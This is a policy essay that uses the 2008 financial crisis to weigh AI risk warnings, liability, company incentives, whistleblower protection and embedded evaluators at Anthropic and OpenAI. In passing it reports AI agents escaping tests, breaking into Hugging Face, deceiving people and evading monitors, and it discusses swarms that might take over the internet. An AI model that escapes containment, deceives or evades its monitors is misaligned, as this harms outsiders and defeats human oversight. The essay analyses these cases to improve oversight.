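In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The past is fairly reassuring if AI is like electricity, but an uneventful record means little if AI is like a chain reaction, because almost nothing happens until the reaction can sustain itself. We cannot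 determine from history which comparison is right.

Companies can count smaller failures, though. They could record how often agents escape from a test and how often an escape leads to an attack on outsiders, and they might have useful rates for both within a year or two. They would still have to guess how much damage a much stronger model would do. Amodei's warning in September was about a swarm that behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face but had greater abilities.

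An official can also ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose the catastrophe would cost five years of output. A precaution that costs 0.1 percent of a year's output and prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent should both want it. If the precaution instead costs 3 percent of a year's output and prevents 30 percent of the harm, the chance has to be above 2 percent, so only the second person should want it. The lack of a base rate is therefore a much stronger objection to expensive precautions than to cheap ones.

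### "This time is different" on both sides

In 2005, the people offering reassurance said that the financial system had changed. In AI, the people giving warnings often say that the system has changed, while those who are less worried tend to stress what has stayed the same. Both groups should name what has changed or stayed the same, show that it affects how harm would occur, and say what observation would prove them wrong.

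*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and researchers would have learned little about those dangers from the extra time. Amodei thinks the picture is now "totally different", because models can do these things and, since about that summer, have been speeding up the development of their successors. People have usually made technologies safer by studying failures before building the next version, and faster development could leave them without the time to do so.

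He is less clear about what would prove him wrong. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet. A year without a takeover would not refute that, since a swarm might be capable of one and never try. It would be a better test to have a swarm attempt a takeover in a large simulated network before September 2027.

Amodei has made a similar demand of others. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. A warning has to be judged on the evidence its author had at the time, not on how early it came, even though those he criticized may feel that he has since come round to their view.

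Kapoor and colleagues have to show that the old delays still work. They think AI is much better at tasks where success is easy to verify than at open-ended ones, and they are testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The results could show that they are wrong before a disaster happens, which Kohn's evidence in 2005 could not do.

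Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow adoption is weaker for attacks than for benefits. A hospital has to decide to use a new drug, but an attacker doesn't need the victim's agreement. Slow adoption and sudden collapse can also occur together, as they did in finance, where securitisation took decades to spread and Bear Stearns collapsed within days. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is why they want more resilience. I think that reply is fair, but they would be conceding that slow adoption offers little protection by itself.

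Sacks argued in September that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But a company's owners can lose no more through liability than the company is worth. Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so paying for $300 billion of damage would hurt its owners badly. Damage of $5 trillion would cost them no more than $1.5 trillion, and the owners of a startup worth $100 million could lose only that much, however great the harm. Liability therefore deters least for the worst disasters and the smallest companies, and small companies are the ones Sacks most wants to spare from new rules.

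### Agreement without action

Many financial leaders denied that the system was in danger, whereas AI leaders often acknowledge the danger and continue developing AI. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the July letter. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

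The letter was easy to sign because signers could keep training the next model without contradicting themselves. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the request, noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was for future mechanisms and not for a slower pace now. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

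The signers' reason for not slowing down alone is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race. Leading the market is worth 10, sharing it 5 and falling behind nothing. The chance of a disaster is 1 percent if neither races, 4 percent if one does and 6 percent if both do. The table shows one company's average payoff.

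| This company | The other company | If a disaster costs it 100 | If a disaster costs it 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 4 | 1 |
| Races | Slows down | 6 | −6 |
| Slows down | Races | −4 | −16 |
| Races | Races | −1 | −19 |

If the company would lose 100 in a disaster, racing is better whatever the other company does, and only an agreement or a law can stop both. If it would lose 400, it does better to slow down whatever the other does, and it needs no agreement. A leader who warns that humanity could permanently lose control of AI implies a loss of something like 400. The excuse can still work if there are many companies, because one company's restraint then hardly changes the chance of disaster, or if the leader believes that whoever took the company's place would be more reckless.

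On 30 November the heads of the main companies went further than the July letter. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

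There has also been some action. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the delay was about a ninth of a year and applied to one company.

Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after his first essay. That is slow given a warning about the next 6 to 12 months, but normal for Congress, especially with an election in between. Officials had also used their existing powers. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

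The companies and the government have each told the other to act. The signers of the July letter asked Washington to act, while Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply "agree not to build it". Rajan describes much the same exchange between bankers and central bankers over coffee in 2005. Antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to slow down, yet Sacks refused to suspend that law to let the companies "form a cartel". Any one company could still slow down by itself.

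### The careful company at the front

Amodei's main reason for continuing to build AI is that a careful company can lead others to act more responsibly, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

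Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the rest, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that setting an example from second place works to some extent, though less powerfully than from the lead.

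Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 percent with a careless company in the lead. If a careful company led instead, its example might cut the chance to 7 percent, while the faster race added 2 points. The total would be 9 percent, so the careful company should stay in the lead. If the faster race added 5 points, the total would be 12 percent, and the company should not stay in the lead. Nobody has measured either effect. Charles Prince also argued that leaving the business would only send his bankers to competitors. An argument for staying in a profitable race deserves more suspicion if it would never justify leaving.

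*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, rejects Amodei's argument. It says that Anthropic warns of AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The signers are unlikely to agree on how dangerous AI is, so their signatures are better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of any particular risk.

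### Warnings that serve the people who give them

The same signers accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and of lobbying for rules that suit it. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the day after they published their statement, the company raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

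Amodei's proposals give the charge of self-interest mixed support. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows everyone equally suits whoever is ahead. But a company that wanted protection would probably also ask for a single federal law to replace stricter state ones, and for immunity from lawsuits if it followed the rules. Amodei instead wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wrote that complying with it should not shield companies from liability.

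Sacks's point about startups depends on which companies the law would cover. A law that applied only to companies training the most capable models would exempt the startup with $10 million in revenue. It would also miss some of the danger, because anyone can download certain smaller models and remove their safeguards.

A self-interested warning still contains some information. Suppose an official thinks a danger is 10 percent likely. A company that profits from sounding alarmed might warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 14 percent. An employee with nothing to gain might warn half the time if the danger were real and 5 percent of the time if it were not, and that warning should raise the estimate to about 53 percent. Either warning would be more convincing if it came with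 evidence the official could check.

Officials may instead react to the person giving the warning. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. That may be a good reason for officials to avoid appearing with them, but it has no bearing on whether their models can escape from a test.

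### What surveys and forecasts add

How well forecasts can replace the missing base rate depends a lot on who is asked and what they are asked. For example, if an AI company asked its own staff and the general public whether AI will make a great scientific discovery by 2030, a much larger share of the staff might say yes.

Staff at AI companies may know more about what is coming, but they also chose to work there and profit if the company succeeds. The managers who bought second homes in 2005 also knew more about mortgages than most people did. Such a survey could not separate knowledge from enthusiasm. Its question would not measure expected danger either, because someone could expect a great discovery with or without a catastrophe.

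Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone have other limits. Suppose the milestone is outperforming the best professionals in every office occupation. If AI surpassed them in 95 percent of occupations by 2032 and in the rest by 2050, the correct answer would be 2050, even though most of the change would have come much earlier. A panel's median date also leaves out the early possibilities that matter most for precautions. Two people can both give 2050 as their median date while one thinks the chance of it happening by 2030 is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent.

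Neither kind of question gives an official the probability of a catastrophe, or an estimate of how much a precaution would reduce it.

### Lessons that carry over

The case for a legal limit on the pace of AI depends on which view is right. A limit appeals to those who see 2008 happening again. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can buy time but think it is a mistake to rely on doing so. Sacks thinks a limit would benefit large companies.

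Finding out where the risks are makes sense on all three views. Supervisors in 2005 could have asked banks which mortgage bonds they held without first deciding whether house prices would fall. For AI, this would mean keeping records of what agents do in tests and letting outsiders inspect those records. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, one of those evaluators, but that is a reason to choose evaluators more carefully. The liability he prefers would also work better with good records, because a court has to establish what a company knew and did.

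Buffers are useful for AI as well as for finance. Capital protects a bank against losses from mortgages and from sources nobody foresaw. The nearest equivalents for AI are ordinary precautions outside the AI companies, such as repairing software quickly, keeping backups and making sure that hospitals and banks can work for a few days without their computers. These would help against an escaped agent, a criminal with a downloaded model or an ordinary software fault, and they would not favor large AI companies over small ones. But capital cannot absorb a loss larger than itself, and backups would do little against AI that could outwit the people restoring them. People who fear that outcome have reason to support these precautions, but also to want much stronger measures.

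## How to test whether an institution dismisses sound warnings

Records help only if somebody acts on them. Citigroup had Bowen's figures on defective loans, and OpenAI had alerts about its agents before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Each of the four explanations for such failures predicts something outsiders could measure, so each can be tested.

The table gives one proposed test for each of the four explanations. Nobody appears to have run these tests on warnings of systemic risk at a bank, a regulator or an AI company.

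| Explanation | Test | Measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared thinking | Reviewers rate the same warning, with its author shown at random as an insider or an outsider | Gap in how many want to follow it up | No gap |
| Career and pay incentives | Reviewers rate the same warning, with the product's release date shown at random as near or far | Gap in how likely they think it is to be right | No gap |
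| Divided authority | A register tracks every warning from the day someone gives it | Days until it reaches someone able to act, and the share that never do | Warnings arrive quickly and people with the power to act reject them |
| Honest misjudgement | Those who warn and those who dismiss both give probabilities for dated events | Error of the forecasts, and whether decisions match them | Dismissers' own probabilities would have justified acting, or they repeat the same error after seeing the results |

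### Showing reviewers different versions of a warning

In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues ran something close to the author test. They sent reviewers a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known younger researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 65 percent of those who saw only the younger researcher's name and 48 percent of those who saw no name.

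A bank or an AI company could test this by asking reviewers to assess old warnings whose outcomes they don't know. Half of the reviewers would be told that a senior colleague wrote the warning, and half that it came from an outside research group. Some difference between the two groups' assessments would be reasonable, because an insider may have seen files that an outsider has not. Each warning should therefore include all its evidence, and reviewers should also say whether the conclusion follows from that evidence, since the answer does not depend on who wrote the warning.

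This test would miss groupthink that leads a group to dismiss insiders and outsiders equally. In June 2005 the Federal Reserve's committee might have rejected warnings from both because they contradicted the belief that banks could absorb a fall in house prices. To check for this, an institution could give half of the reviewers a calculation that supports the group's belief, and the other half one that contradicts it but uses the same method and contains the same mistakes. If the reviewers test their own premises, both halves should find the mistakes equally often.

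The release-date test needs similar care. A release two weeks away can be a good reason to decide differently, since a delay may break promises to customers. But the date doesn't affect whether the warning is true, so reviewers should state separately how likely the warning is to be right and what the company should do.

Half of the reviewers should also answer anonymously, to separate fear from self-deception. Suppose reviewers who sign their names put the chance of a serious fault at 30 percent when the release is six months away, but at 15 percent when it is two weeks away. If anonymous reviewers still say 30 percent at two weeks, those who signed were probably hiding their doubts. If they also say 15 percent, the deadline seems to have changed what people believe, as in Bénabou's model of denial.

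Reviewers in an exercise have no bonus at stake, so the test probably understates the effect of a real deadline. A large gap would therefore be stronger evidence that the institution dismisses sound warnings than no gap would be that it doesn't.

### A register of warnings

For each warning, the register would record who gave it and when, what mechanism and evidence it described, when it first reached someone able to act, what that person decided, and their written reason. Bowen's entry would have shown a 17-month gap between his first warning to managers and his email to board member Robert Rubin. The two OpenAI employees emailed executives directly, so their entry would have shown almost no delay.

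The written reason for dismissing a warning matters as much as the dates. Reviewers who do not know the outcome could judge whether the reason answers the warning. If someone warns that a company's monitoring is too weak, "our monitors caught 95 percent of the faults we planted" answers the warning, even if it later proves mistaken, but "we have to release on time" does not. Such a review judges a dismissal by what people knew at the time, and it works equally well for warnings that turn out to be false alarms.

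A complete register would also contain warnings of problems that never occurred, which most histories of 2008 leave out. But managers may ask staff not to file awkward warnings, and some staff may prefer not to put theirs in writing. Outsiders could estimate how many entries are missing by interviewing employees. Suppose the register has 60 warnings, interviews uncover 20, and 12 of those 20 are in the register. This suggests that the register holds about 60 percent of all warnings, and that there were about 100 in total. The true total is probably higher, because people who are afraid to use the register may also be afraid to talk to an interviewer.

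### Scoring both sides

People who warn of a risk and people who dismiss the warning usually disagree about probabilities without stating them. If both write down the probability that a specific event will happen by a set date, someone can later compare their forecasts using Brier scores. A Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

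Suppose one person warns of ten events and gives each a 30 percent chance, while another dismisses all ten warnings and gives each event a 2 percent chance. If an event happens, the warner scores 0.7 squared, or 0.49, and the dismisser scores 0.98 squared, or about 0.96. If it doesn't happen, the warner scores 0.09 and the dismisser scores 0.0004.

| Events that happen out of ten | Warner's total | Dismisser's total |
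|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| One | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Two | 1.70 | 1.92 |

The forecaster whose estimate is closer to the actual frequency gets the better score, so the warner scores better if more than 16 percent of the events happen, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Two events out of ten are enough, even though the other eight do not happen.

A dismisser can be the better forecaster and still make the worse decision. Suppose one event happens in ten cases, and the dismisser's forecasts score better. If a precaution costs 1 and each event would cause a loss of 20, taking the precaution all ten times would have cost 10 and saved 20. The dismisser may have made an honest mistake, because at a forecast of 2 percent the precaution would not have seemed worthwhile. But if the dismisser had written down 10 percent and still done nothing, misjudged odds could not explain the inaction.

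Brier scores also discourage people from overstating or understating a risk. Lower scores are better, and a person who thinks an event is 20 percent likely can expect a score of 0.160 by forecasting 20 percent, 0.170 by forecasting 30 percent and 0.192 by forecasting 2 percent.

When a precaution works, the person who correctly warned of the danger can look wrong. Forecasts should therefore say what will happen if nobody acts, and the comparison should include only warnings that the institution dismissed.

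### Why the events have to be small and early

Forecasts of a catastrophe cannot be scored in time to be useful. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. Even if the first person is right, there is a 35 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second person would score better in each of those years. The first person would score better only after the catastrophe had happened.

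The two sides should instead forecast earlier events that would probably occur if the warning were sound. In 2006, these could have included borrowers missing one of their first few payments on new subprime loans, or a bank having to take back assets it had supposedly sold. For AI, they could include an agent accessing the internet during a test that forbids it, or a company's monitors failing to notice planted misconduct for a whole day.

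An event that is much more likely under the warner's theory than the dismisser's can change an observer's mind a good deal. Suppose the event has a 40 percent chance of happening within six months under the warner's theory and a 5 percent chance under the dismisser's. An observer who initially thought the two theories equally likely should be 89 percent confident in the warner's theory if the event happens, and 39 percent confident if it does not.

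But small events are an imperfect guide to large ones. An escape by a much stronger agent might do a great deal of damage even if ten escapes by weak agents did none. A company can also stop the small events for a while without removing their cause, as OpenAI did with its fixes in July. Forecasters would need to add new events as the models change.

### Risk managers with real power

If the tests show that an institution dismisses sound warnings, it could give more power to the people whose job is to deliver them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied this by building an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were at large American bank holding companies. The index covered whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

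Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, were less exposed to very large losses, and performed better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also tended to be followed by lower exposure to large losses and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that hiring a powerful risk officer makes a bank safer, because a cautious board may both appoint strong risk managers and avoid dangerous loans. A senior risk officer can also override a warning, as Citigroup's chief risk officer did, by Bowen's account, in overruling underwriters.

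*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most had not committed to having an executive in charge of risk, so the median score on that measure was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best practice of each of its competitors would have scored 75 percent on governance as a whole, compared with a median of 20 percent, so most could have improved without inventing anything new. The grades cover only written policies as of 2025, and some companies may have done more in practice.

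### Legal protection and rewards

People who doubt that a risk officer will listen can go outside the company. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 people chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it to outsiders. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their warnings. Retaliation was common, as it was in the fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied.

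The sample consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. It would leave out a problem that a manager fixed after one conversation, so the study cannot show how often internal reports work. The study does suggest that people who go public have often tried to warn someone inside first.

California has gone further than most places in protecting AI workers who report dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more open. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and the law took effect in January 2026.

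California's SB 53 bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

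The law also comes close to requiring a register. Large developers must let these employees report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on what the company is doing about their report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. But the law does not require a company to explain a dismissal to anyone outside the company.

It also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who notices a danger may have to rely on more general laws. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring would have been protected only if they had such a job and reasonable cause to believe that the weakness could lead to harm on that scale. The Hugging Face breach seems to have caused far less harm than that.

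US federal law most strongly protects people who report breaches of particular laws, such as securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill from May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or substantial dangers to the public.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. A company that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. Under the timetable of the EU's AI Act, the directive has covered breaches of that Act since August 2026. But it protects reports of breaches, so someone who warns that a lawful test is dangerous may have weaker protection than in California.

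Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Money seemed to be a motive in only 27 percent of the 30 cases, but few of the whistleblowers could have expected a reward, so this is weak evidence about whether rewards work. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing.

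This model does not suit AI well. SB 53 offers no reward. Stelling and colleagues put its maximum fine at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000. Some AI researchers could lose far more by giving up their jobs. A warning about something legal would produce no fine to share. An official body could instead pay a fixed sum when independent reviewers judge a warning credible, whether or not anyone broke a rule or the harm occurred. Such payments would need a strict standard of evidence, or they would attract many weak warnings.

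### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can check how a company handles warnings much better if they work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem began much earlier in development. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

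In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's previous review had much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, although it removed nothing.

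METR's staff had been working at Anthropic for two months by the time of the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they were there from 12 August to 29 October, did the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

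The visit also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

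In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An early warning threshold is of little use if only the company that sets it can tell whether its models have crossed it.

Readers still have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

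OpenAI followed in November with more limited terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two organisations.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
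|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed topics, with limits on talking to staff | A handful of models and selected tests, with more if OpenAI agrees |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

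Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

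Limits on talking to staff matter more than limits on testing models when evaluators are looking for dismissed warnings. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This rule helps keep rumours out of their reports, but it may also keep out a dismissed warning that only one person remembers. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, which gives the company some reason to cooperate.

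*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but may also censor themselves. Self-censorship seems especially likely at OpenAI, where one of the three safety researchers dismissed in October said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

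Evaluators could publish counts when they cannot publish details. They could report, for example, that eleven employees had described warnings to them and that the company's register contained only four of those warnings. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so even unpublished findings should reach people with some power to act. But evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle, even if they accept no payment.

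### Floods, gaming and confidentiality

A system that welcomes warnings may receive too many. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. They cite an estimate that 30 to 50 staff handle the tips, which would mean roughly 500 to 830 per person each year. The 47 awards understate how many tips were useful, because a good tip can take years to lead to a penalty or never lead to one. An AI company would receive far fewer warnings, but staff might still file them mainly to protect themselves from blame.

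Scoring forecasts discourages people from overstating the probability that their warnings will come true. Someone who files 100 warnings at 30 percent, of which two come true, gets a total Brier score of 9.80, where lower is better. Someone who honestly put them all at 2 percent would get 1.96. But requiring a probability could silence an engineer who has seen something alarming and doesn't know how to put a number on it. An institution would do better to accept warnings without a probability and ask a separate group of forecasters to supply one.

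Managers may try to game the register by giving the same polite reason for dismissing every warning. With the board's consent, evaluators could plant a few faults in a test system, have a trusted employee report them, and measure how long each report takes to reach someone who acts. An outside body should also decide whether the forecast events have happened, since a company that wants a good score could define an escape so narrowly that no event would qualify.

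Confidentiality is a stronger reason not to publish the register than not to keep one. A warning may describe a weakness that attackers could use, and outside reviewers can leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and having them read the most sensitive documents in a secure room. The company could publish only totals, such as how many warnings reached someone able to act within a week. Even totals can identify someone if a three-person team has raised one warning, so the company should combine the figures for small teams.

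Small samples are a harder problem. Suppose 40 percent of reviewers would follow up a warning from an insider, but only 20 percent would follow up the same warning from an outsider. Researchers would need about 80 reviewers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Few companies have that many suitable reviewers, but several could run the same test and combine their results.

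A small number of forecasts can also make the dismisser look better when the warner is right. Suppose the warner correctly gives each of ten independent events a 30 percent chance of happening. There is still a 15 percent chance that at most one will happen and the dismisser will look better. With 50 independent events, the chance that the dismisser will look better falls below 1 percent. A company might reach 50 within a year or two by counting unauthorised internet access during tests, but it would take much longer if it counted only break-ins at other companies.
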